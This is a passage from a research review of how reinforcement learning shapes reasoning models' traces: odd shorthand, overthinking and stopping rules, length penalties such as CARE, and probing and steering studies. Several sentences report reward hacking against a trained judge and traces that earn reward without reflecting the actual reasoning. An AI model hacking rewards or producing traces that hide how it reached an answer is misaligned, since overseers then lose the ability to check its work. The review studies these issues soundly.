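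The shorthand of DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model trained with such a penalty, is evidence against this explanation. While solving puzzles about the order of events named after animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". These abbreviations save a person some writing, but "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two. Restoring the full words in one 92-token passage shortened it to 89 tokens. The model seems to have copied the way people abbreviate their notes, even though this didn't save it any tokens.

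The model's occasional Chinese also suggests that it is imitating people. In one trace it wrote 也不知到, a misspelling of 也不知道, "also don't know". The last characters sound the same, so people who type Chinese phonetically easily confuse them. A model doesn't type phonetically, so it presumably learned the mistake from human text. These are a few chosen examples from one model, but they show that a trace can look alien and still imitate people.

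A second explanation is drift. Because GRPO reinforces every token in a successful attempt, an odd word can become more common by chance even if it doesn't help solve the problem. A reward for right answers alone doesn't push the model back toward normal usage. Drift needn't reduce accuracy, but it could make traces hard for people to check.

Strange text can also be a by-product of later training. Researchers who examined o3 before its safety training found that it already used some words in unusual ways, but that the long repetitions mostly appeared afterwards. Training for right answers may therefore have caused the unusual meanings but not the repetitions, which are the most famous gibberish. Alternatively, the strange words may mean nothing but give the network more steps in which to compute.

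These explanations predict different results if researchers edit a trace and let the model continue from it.

| Explanation | After rewriting the strange text in plain words | After deleting it | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient code | Lower accuracy or a longer trace | Lower accuracy | Does it take fewer tokens than plain text? |
| More steps to compute | Little change if the length is the same | Lower accuracy | Does meaningless filler work as well? |
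| Drift | Little change | Little change | Do repeated training runs favour different words? |
| By-product of later training | Little change | Little change | Is it absent from copies saved before that stage? |
| Faulty set-up | Equal or higher accuracy | Little change or higher accuracy | Does it vanish when another company runs the model? |

Any edit also leaves the model with text it wouldn't have written itself, which could lower accuracy even if the strange words had no function. To account for this, researchers would need to make similar edits to ordinary passages and compare how much accuracy falls. More than one explanation may be true of the same model, as o3's two kinds of strangeness suggest.

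Comparing different companies' models gives limited evidence of how reinforcement learning affects their reasoning traces, because developers also influence how their models write. Anthropic reportedly trained earlier Claude models partly on how their reasoning read, and later ones started from examples those models had written. Claude's clearer traces are therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning leaves ordinary English intact. A cleaner test would train copies of one base model on right answers alone, without rewriting their traces or rewarding the use of any particular language, and save them at regular intervals. Among the large models, R1-Zero comes closest to this, and it mixed languages.

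## Whether the visible strategies help, and how much effort they waste

A habit such as writing "wait" can become more common under GRPO without contributing to the answer. Researchers have tested whether such habits help by comparing traces with and without them, and by altering traces to see whether the answer changes.

### When a model changes course

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched more than a million traces for changes of strategy. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way. They also trained two larger models on mathematics alone. During each run they regularly saved copies of the model and sampled eight attempts per problem from each copy, at several temperatures.

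A trace counted as containing a shift only if it included a cue such as "wait" or "let's try" and also dropped or corrected its earlier plan. GPT-4o judged whether the plan had changed, and it agreed with human labellers about as well as experts agree with one another.

Shifts appeared in 6.3% of all traces. Most of those came from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing, so the mathematics results are more useful.

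| Model, on MATH-500 | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

Part of the gap arises because harder problems prompt more shifts. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for which problem was being solved, the smallest model's deficit fell from 18 points to about 8. The shifts may not have caused the remaining 8 points either, because a model may be more likely to shift when an attempt is already going badly. The paper calls shifts "symptoms of unstable inference behavior", and the data support that description better than the claim that shifts cause wrong answers.

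The models also had little room to recover from a bad start. The instructions for mathematics set a limit of 750 tokens, and training raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 31% to 35%. DeepSeek-R1, tested with matching instructions, got a little over half of MATH-500 right, whereas the paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports 97.3%. The study also gives inconsistent rates of shifts for R1, 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another. So it is good evidence that small models with short traces rarely benefit from changing course, but weak evidence about large reasoning models.

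Reconsidering might still help when the model is unsure. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, $-\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$, where $p(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to $v$ as the next token. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In the most uncertain fifth of mathematics traces, those with a shift were 7 points less accurate than those without, but there was no clear effect in either direction after adjusting for the problem. In the other four fifths, traces with a shift were 23 points less accurate.

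d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then triggered reconsideration themselves. They ran every question a second time with an added sentence, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and they report larger gains where the model had been most uncertain. The second run corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, so it broke about one answer for every two it repaired. The comparison doesn't include a second run with a neutral sentence, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the instruction from that of another try.

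### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Checking and backtracking can matter only if the model uses what it writes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduced two measures of whether it does.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut a trace of $T$ tokens after $k$ tokens and make the model answer at once. They record the probability $p_k$ of the answer that the model gave after its full trace, and compare it with $p_T$, the probability of that answer given the whole trace:

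$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the distributions are those of two weighted coins, which land heads with probabilities $p_k$ and $p_T$. Suppose a model assigns its eventual answer a probability of 10% during the first 80% of the trace and 90% after that. The divergence between 10% and 90% is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms), so CIR is $0.8 \times 0.37 \approx 0.29$. If the probability had been 90% from the first token, CIR would be 0.

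Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether another reader could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask GPT-4o-mini to solve the problem twice, once from the question and the trace and once from the trace alone. SR is the share of cases where the two results match. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks with outcome rewards. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a matrix flipping and cropping task, for instance, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices.

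To test whether the model needed its traces, they trained another copy to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copy that answered immediately scored about 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, the copy that reasoned was 18 points ahead. So the same outcome reward produced traces that helped on some tasks and were nearly useless on others.

On eight tasks with very low scores, training a model to imitate 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and also raised accuracy. Adding CIR or SR to the reward raised both measures, but accuracy stayed about the same, so on these tasks a model can come to rely on its trace without getting better at the task.

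The result doesn't hold for hard mathematics, where writing out the reasoning clearly helps. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six open reasoning models with up to about 32 billion parameters. The models averaged 13% on the AIME without any reasoning and 67% after full reasoning traces. On the easier MATH-500, the averages were 69% and 95%.

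CIR can also be low because the reasoning was needed but went on too long. If a model works out the answer in the first tenth of its trace and spends the rest checking it, CIR in the example above is only about 0.04, even though the first tenth was essential.

### Reasoning past the right answer

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest point at which a model could have answered correctly. They split each trace into steps at its line breaks and made the model answer after every step. Most of their tests involved questions about images, but they also tested two models on text alone. In the table, "first right answer" means the trace stops as soon as a forced answer is correct.

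| Model and test | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, first right answer | Steps, full trace | Steps, first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 373 | 30 |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 126 | 29 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514 | 145 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177 | 31 |

Caldarella and colleagues distinguish verbose overthinking, in which a model keeps its right answer but wastes text, from harmful overthinking, in which it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Qwen3 overthought harmfully on a third of the AIME problems. In the image tests, another model classified the errors that led to right answers being replaced. Most were misreadings of the image or faulty logic, and relatively few were calculation mistakes.

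These gaps overstate what a model could gain by stopping earlier. To stop at the first right answer, the model would have to know already which answer is right. Each step also gives the model another chance to be right by luck, as extra attempts do for pass@k. On a four-option question, four independent guesses include the right answer 68% of the time, and these traces gave the model more than a hundred chances, though not independent ones. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones, the opposite of what guessing would produce. That is a good argument against pure guessing, but a model may still briefly consider the right answer without a good reason to prefer it.

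The gap is therefore an upper bound on what any stopping rule could gain from those traces. A rule that a model could really use is to stop once the forced answer has stayed the same for several steps in a row. Averaged over the image tests, it had these results:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 17.2 |
| Same answer for 5 steps | 64.3% | 8.9 |
| Same answer for 2 steps | 63.2% | 5.1 |

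The rule removed at least half of the text and lowered accuracy by two or three points. It recovered none of the accuracy lost to harmful overthinking, because a model can give the same wrong answer for five steps in a row and find the right one later.

### How much better a stopping rule could be

Guan and colleagues measured this more carefully. They took 16 traces per question from each of their six models, cut them roughly every 256 tokens, and sampled 16 answers at each cut. They defined the best stopping point as the earliest cut with the highest share of right answers. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after that point, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.0 points lower than at that point.

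| Test | Tokens after the best point | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.9% | 12.4 points |

MATH-500 had the most surplus text and the smallest loss, so wasted effort and lost accuracy are partly separate problems. The 64.3% figure may also overstate the waste. If a model never gets a question right at any cut, all the cuts tie for best and the earliest is the start of the trace, so all of its reasoning counts as surplus even though it was still searching for an answer.

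Part of the lost accuracy comes from picking the best of many noisy measurements. Suppose a trace has a constant 50% chance of leading to a right answer at each of 32 cuts, which is about the average number. With 16 answers per cut, luck alone makes the best cut look about 75% accurate, so the trace appears to lose 25 points. Guan and colleagues found a loss of 9.0 points with 16 answers per cut, and when they recalculated it with only 4, 8 and 12, they got 11.1, 9.9 and 9.3 points. These four values closely fit $7.0 + 8.2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of answers per cut. If that pattern continues, the loss with unlimited answers would be about 7 points, which is still substantial but still depends on choosing the best cut in hindsight.

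They then calculated the highest score that three kinds of stopping rule could reach with hindsight at every choice. Full reasoning scored 72.3% on this measure.

| What the rule chooses | Best possible accuracy | Token budget needed to match full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, for each question | about 73% | 71% |
| A token limit for each question | about 76% | 35% |
| A stopping point for each trace | about 81% | 14% |

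Choosing a stopping point for each trace can save much more effort than setting a limit for each question, because the same model can solve the same question early in one trace and late in another. A good stopping rule therefore has to depend on how the current attempt is going, not only on how hard the question looks.

Guan and colleagues also tested one published method of each kind. ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question whether reasoning will be worthwhile. Predictive Scheduling predicts from the question how many tokens the reasoning will take. ThinkBrake stops the reasoning when the token that would end it becomes nearly as probable as the most likely alternative. All three fell short of the hindsight optimum for their kind, so they don't fully achieve even the modest gains available to the simpler rules.

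### Giving up too early, and starting afresh

Models can also make the opposite mistake, underthinking, in which they abandon a promising approach before working it out. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on this by Yue Wang and others. A model that writes "alternatively" every few lines may look thorough without finishing any of the approaches it starts.

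Measurements by He and colleagues fit the idea that a trace can be too short as well as too long. They sampled 64 answers per question from Qwen3 models on two sets of mathematics problems. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest for traces near the average length of its correct traces, and lower for shorter and longer ones. On easier and harder questions, accuracy varied little with length. These are correlations, and a short trace may be wrong because the model misread the question rather than because it stopped reasoning too early. But they undermine the common assumption that harder questions should always get more tokens.

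If an approach fails, a model can back up within the same trace or start a new one. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of tokens, and a simple calculation shows what the result depends on. Suppose a problem needs a set-up that takes 3,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time. Each approach tried after that takes 1,000 tokens and works 25% of the time if the set-up is right. The model recognizes a right answer when it finds one, but never repairs a bad set-up within a trace.

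| Total tokens | One trace with backtracking | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 74% (9 approaches) | 49% (3 attempts) |
| 40,000 | 80% (37 approaches) | 89% (10 attempts) |

Backtracking does better than independent attempts when tokens are limited, because the model does the set-up only once. With many tokens, independent attempts do better because a mistake in one set-up doesn't affect the others. The best strategy would combine the two, and the right mixture depends on how often the model gets the early steps wrong without noticing.

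Existing results don't test this directly. A majority vote over 16 attempts raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, so independent attempts do help a model that already backtracks. But they used 16 times as much computation, and DeepSeek did not compare them with a single trace that was 16 times as long. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's second run has a similar limitation, because it used extra computation that the first run didn't have.

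### Puzzles that a short program can solve

For some problems, writing out the reasoning is a poor strategy even when the model does it well. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on puzzles that require turning one arrangement of items into another using a fixed set of moves. A simple search program finds the shortest solution in under a tenth of a second. Models working in text got 17–42% of the puzzles right, while models that could use tools such as a program interpreter got 76–94%.

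GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% on puzzles that need 10 moves to 34% on those that need 30. If the risk of error per move were constant, accuracy at 30 moves would be $0.78^3 \approx 47\%$, so the risk per move rose as solutions got longer. Encouraging a model to write more raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, and training one on traces of the ideal length raised it by 0.9.

The paper attributes this to a limit in how transformers keep track of earlier steps, but one training experiment is weak evidence for a limit that no training could overcome. The comparison with tools is more convincing. If a model has no interpreter during training, reinforcement learning from outcome rewards can only improve its calculations in text, even if the best strategy is to write ten lines of code.

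### Why training leaves the waste in place

Very inefficient methods can earn almost full reward, and in Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof, training favours short traces only where extra steps risk an error. This suggests that training should remove overthinking that causes errors more readily than overthinking that only adds length. But reconsidering an answer can also correct it, and in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's second run, it corrected two answers for each one it made wrong. A reward for right answers would reinforce this habit overall, although a model that reconsidered only its wrong answers would do much better.

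This selective habit is hard to learn because GRPO gives every token in a trace the same credit. Training reinforces needless checks as strongly as the solution they follow. If a model reaches a right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one, training discourages the correct solution too.

The length limit that developers set in training also affects how long a model's traces become. R1-Zero's traces jumped in length when DeepSeek doubled its limit. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B with a limit of 6,144 tokens, though its answers had averaged about 11,100 in their tests. Ordinary GRPO with no length penalty reduced that average to about 7,800 and raised accuracy by two points. Traces that hit the limit before finishing earned nothing, so training favoured those that finished.

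Finally, training reinforces whatever the checker accepts. A program that compares only final answers can't detect a vague or faulty trace, so the empty plans in Yu and colleagues' matrix task could earn full reward. It would also reward the trace published by Yue and colleagues, in which two arithmetic errors cancel out.

Replacing the program with a trained judge introduces other faults. DeepSeek trained its judge of helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, keeping the preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the judge wouldn't learn to favour long ones. Reward hacking still occurred, so the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. A judge that scored the quality of each reasoning step could detect some of the wasted effort, but a model might learn to hack that judge's reward too.

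### What a length penalty changes

Suppose a model has two strategies for a problem, a short one that takes 2,000 tokens and a thorough one that takes 8,000, and both are right 75% of the time. In a group of 16 attempts, the model uses each strategy eight times and succeeds with each six times. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The total for either strategy is $6 \times 0.58 - 2 \times 1.73 \approx 0$, so training doesn't favor the short strategy, even though it uses a quarter as many tokens.

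He and colleagues tested a simple length penalty, with the reward

$$r = y - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the length of the trace and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum allowed. If $L_{\max}$ is 16,000, the brief strategy loses 0.125 per attempt and the thorough one loses 0.5. The totals of their advantages become about +3.2 and −3.2, and training now favours the brief strategy.

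The same penalty can be harmful on a harder problem. If the brief strategy works 10% of the time and the thorough one 30%, their average rewards are −0.025 and −0.2. Training would favour the brief strategy even though it succeeds only a third as often.

A smaller penalty would fix this case but not the hardest ones. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem fail, eight of them brief and eight thorough. The model would learn nothing from them without a penalty, but with one, the brief attempts get an advantage of +1 and the thorough ones get −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these values stay the same however small the penalty is. The model therefore learns to make brief attempts on the problems where it most needs to explore.

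One way around this is to apply the penalty only to right answers. The rewards are then all zero again when every attempt fails. On the problem with success rates of 10% and 30%, the average rewards become $0.1 \times 0.875 \approx 0.09$ and $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, so the thorough strategy earns more. It would still earn less if its accuracy advantage were small enough, and no single penalty can suit every problem.

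The simple penalty also became unstable in practice. When He and colleagues used it on Qwen3-4B, traces first got shorter without losing accuracy, then grew again, mostly because wrong answers became longer. The researchers suspect that pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, leaving incoherent text. Rewarding length instead made traces longer, but in later training much of the extra text seemed to be repetition.

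Their alternative, called CARE, sorts the 16 attempts at each question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. If the shorter half did better, CARE penalizes length on that question. If the longer half did better, it rewards length, and if they tie, it ignores length. The table gives averages over four sets of competition problems for Qwen3-4B. ALP and DAST are earlier methods that adjust the pressure on length to the difficulty of the question.

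| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 52.7% | 11,078 |
| GRPO, right answers only | 54.8% | 7,767 |
| GRPO with ALP | 54.9% | 7,389 |
| GRPO with DAST | 44.1% | 11,811 |
| GRPO with CARE | 57.4% | 6,907 |

CARE also had the highest average accuracy and used the fewest tokens on the 1.7-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, though it beat ordinary GRPO by only a point on the 8-billion-parameter model. On Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO under its tight limit accounted for most of the reduction in length, and CARE removed about another 900 tokens.

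CARE avoids teaching the model to fail quickly, because a group with no right answers always ties. But a group with only right answers also ties, so CARE puts no direct pressure on length for questions the model has mastered. It also does not systematically favour the shorter of two equally accurate strategies, like the brief and thorough ones above. It shortens traces where length seems to hurt accuracy, but does little to remove text that is merely unnecessary.

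## What the inside of the network shows

A model can write reasoning it doesn't use and work things out without writing them down, so researchers also study the network's internal activity to find out what reward has changed. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, and each layer updates the list by adding to those numbers. Researchers call the list at a given layer the token's activation, $h$. They treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, where a direction can represent a piece of information, such as "this line of work is failing".

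### Reading, steering and replacing activity

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from an activation. It usually computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the probe works on new examples, the activation contains the information, but the network may not use it. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe and then showed them boards that can't arise in a legal game. Probes distinguished these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer tested, yet the models kept suggesting ordinary moves.

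A steering vector tests whether a direction can cause a behaviour. One way to get such a vector is to average the activations from just before the behaviour and subtract the average over all comparable positions:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{before the behaviour}} - \bar{h}_{\text{all}}$$

While the model writes, researchers replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If this makes the behaviour more common than adding a random vector of the same size does, the direction $v$ can cause it, but the network may normally produce the behaviour in some other way.

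Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the activation from another. Nagar and Tan made 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. They ran the model on one board and, at the last position before its answer, replaced the layer 25 (of 28) activation with the one from the other board. The model then chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the replacement. Activations from an unrelated board changed the move as intended in only 12 cases, so the effect came from the board's content and not from the disturbance of replacing an activation.

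The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, and Nagar and Tan conclude that the late layers hold the decision. But earlier layers may do much of their computation at the positions where the prompt describes the board. The late layers could still read the original board from those positions, whatever the researchers had put into the answer position.

Finally, researchers can remove a part of the network (ablation), for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average. If a strategy then disappears while other abilities survive, it depended on that part. A strategy that normally uses the part may still survive if another part takes over.

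### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

If a base model already has the habits of a reasoning model, researchers should be able to bring them out without changing its parameters. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, were trained by reinforcement learning alone. Four others were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B was trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning.

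Venhoff and colleagues first sorted the reasoning models' sentences into categories, without deciding beforehand what the categories should be. They averaged the activations in each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that, in this case, represents each sentence using only a few directions from a fixed list, which had 5 to 15 entries in the versions they chose. Another language model then described what the sentences that went with each direction had in common, such as numerical calculation. When they retrained one autoencoder from five random starting points, 93% of its directions matched between runs.

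Next, the researchers ran the reasoning model's traces through the base model and found the tokens where the two models would have chosen differently. The autoencoder assigned each of these tokens to a category. For each category, the researchers trained a steering vector to make the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's tokens. A small additional network learned how strongly to apply each vector.

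In the last step, the base model generated new solutions while the reasoning model ran alongside it. If both models predicted the same next token, the program added it to the trace. If their predictions differed, the program used the reasoning model's activation to identify the category, then steered the base model with that category's vector. The base model still produced the token, whereas in the replacement experiment by Zhang and colleagues the trained model supplied it.

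The table gives this hybrid's accuracy on MATH-500 and the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that it recovered.

| Base model | How the reasoning model learned | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
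| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Imitation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Imitation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning and 11% of the gain from imitation. (The 11% matches the paper's results only if QwQ-32B is included; the four pure imitation pairs average 8.5%.) Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation gives it new ones. The two pairs that share Qwen2.5-32B as a base model make the clearest comparison, because their gains are also similar in size. In those pairs, the hybrids recovered 60% of the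 gain from reinforcement learning and 15% of the gain from imitation.

A circuit study that Hu and colleagues describe in their survey points to the same conclusion. It found that imitation training activated many new attention heads (the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens), while GRPO activated far fewer. However, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for imitation may be low partly because they failed to find good vectors.

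Their conclusion about reinforcement learning fits small models better than large ones. On MATH-500 and a similar set of harder problems, the hybrids recovered about 93% of the gain for the two smallest models but only 52% for the two largest, leaving nearly half of the larger models' gain unexplained.

Some of the recovered gain may also have little to do with reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter one on all three sets of problems, which suggests that it often lost points because of formatting or rambling rather than a lack of ability. If so, steering that made its solutions more orderly would raise its score, and the improvement would be counted as recovered reasoning.

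The experiment also can't completely separate out the base model's contribution, because the reasoning model guides it throughout. In a 1,000-token trace with 80 steered tokens, the choice among 15 categories could carry up to about 310 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only 10. This weakens Venhoff and colleagues' argument that steering 5–12% of the tokens with a handful of vectors can't pass on enough information to determine the answers. The vectors are unlikely to encode answers, since each one had to work on many different problems. But the steering may well pass on information from the reasoning model about when the current approach is failing.

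Even if a base model can already check its work and change course, it still has a lot to learn about when to do so, and that judgement is a large part of what makes a strategy good. When the researchers steered at random positions, the 1.5-billion-parameter hybrid did worse than its base model, and the 32-billion-parameter hybrid recovered only 28% of the gain, compared with about 77% for the full method. Choosing the category at random reduced recovery to 20–28%.

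### An old direction with a new use

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They had GPT-4o mark the backtracking in the reasoning model's traces, then ran the traces through both models and calculated a steering vector from each model's activations. The best vectors came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

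The base model's vector made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, about as effectively as the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector had this effect on the base model. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and random directions in such a large space score close to 0. The base model therefore already had much the same direction, but only the reasoning model responded to it by backtracking.

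Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction stands for something more abstract than the word "wait". They compared it with the directions that the network uses to choose its output words and found no significant match at the layer where steering worked best, so it doesn't simply raise the probability of "wait". Since the base model was reading traces in which the writer was about to change course, the direction may represent doubt or a sense that something is wrong. A model trained on ordinary text would need to recognize doubt to predict what people write next, even if it rarely reconsidered its own work.

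This result fits with Venhoff and colleagues' failed attempt to rebuild the same reasoning model from the same base. Their hybrid recovered 1% of the gain on MATH-500 and did slightly worse than the base model on the other two sets of problems. The base model had a useful signal but apparently lacked the connection that would make it change course in response.

The study can't show whether reinforcement learning makes such connections, because this reasoning model learned by imitation. The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It was active in much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracked without it or didn't backtrack when it was active. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, although adding the direction had a much larger effect.

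Whether backtracking was "already there" before training depends on whether we count the information it uses or that information's effect on behaviour. The information came from the base model, but the effect was new. A probe that found the same information before and after training would not detect the new effect.

### Vectors trained by reward

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors directly with reinforcement learning. In each model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they added one vector to every token's activation at a chosen layer and adjusted only that vector to increase the reward from right answers. Some of the same researchers had previously found that training vectors at every layer together can match training the whole network.

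Such a vector is the same for every problem and every token, so it can only shift how the frozen network behaves in general and can't contain a plan for any particular problem. If it produces a large gain, the network must already have had most of the ability it needed.

A single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the gap between the base model and the fully trained model. No later layer processes the result, so the vector acts directly on the choice of words. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. Adding one word therefore produced more than a third of the gain from full training on this model, much like the opening "Alright" in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. In Llama,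 the vector made "Step" more likely and had a smaller effect.

A vector one layer earlier did better. To find out how it worked, the researchers added it at different points inside the final layer. Most of its effect on Qwen came from the part of the layer that processes each token separately and from a direct effect on the choice of words, rather than from changing which tokens the attention heads attended to. The vector made words about process more likely, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", along with symbols that start a new line or a comment in code. Sinii and colleagues suggest that choosing "calculations" may keep the model from ending its answer too early.

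Vectors at different layers didn't all do the same thing. By the time an early vector's effect reached later layers, it was nearly perpendicular to the vectors that training had found there. Reward can therefore improve the same frozen model through several mechanisms, so finding one that works doesn't show that ordinary training uses it.

The vectors also worked to some extent in related models. Those trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-following version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. These results are strong evidence of sharpening in the models tested, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose accuracy also rose with random rewards, is an unusually favourable case.

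### Following the network through training

Comparing two finished models can't show when a change happened. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, therefore examined 13 saved copies of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, from steps 200 to 2,600 of its reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, single-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%.

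To test whether the model had become better at recognizing mistakes, the researchers put errors into correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and let the model continue. They then trained probes to detect the error from the model's activations at a later step that depended on the wrong number. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen example with an error above one without. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. For the add-3 error, scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across all 13 copies of the model, with no clear trend. Another probe, trained to tell early copies from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps.

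Bangera and Gupta infer that training changed how the model gives its answers and not how it reasons. This goes beyond their evidence. The first copy of the model they tested had already had 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so they could not see what changed during those steps. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points after that, which may be too little to show clearly in the activations. In another version of the test, the error probe scored 0.98 at one layer from the start, leaving almost no room for improvement. Training could also lead a model to act on information its activations already contained, as with backtracking in Llama.

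They also treat the high coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge. But if training only made existing solutions more likely, there is no particular reason for coverage to rise. The rise is also weak evidence for discovery, since it amounts to just three more problems solved out of 128.

Tic-tac-toe allows a stricter test because a computer can calculate the best moves in all 5,478 positions. Nagar and Tan used GRPO to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose the best moves. The trained models did so in 27–76% of positions, depending on the model and the training setup, compared with at most 8% for the original models using the same answer format. In positions with at least five legal moves, even the strongest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose a best move only 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random play.

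Probes could read simple facts, such as whose turn it was, perfectly both before and after training. Their scores for more strategic concepts, such as whether a player had to block, were well below perfect and changed by no more than 0.005. Training did make the stage of the game much more prominent in the middle layers, and the player's turn less so. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to make better use of what the prompt already contained, not to reason about strategy.

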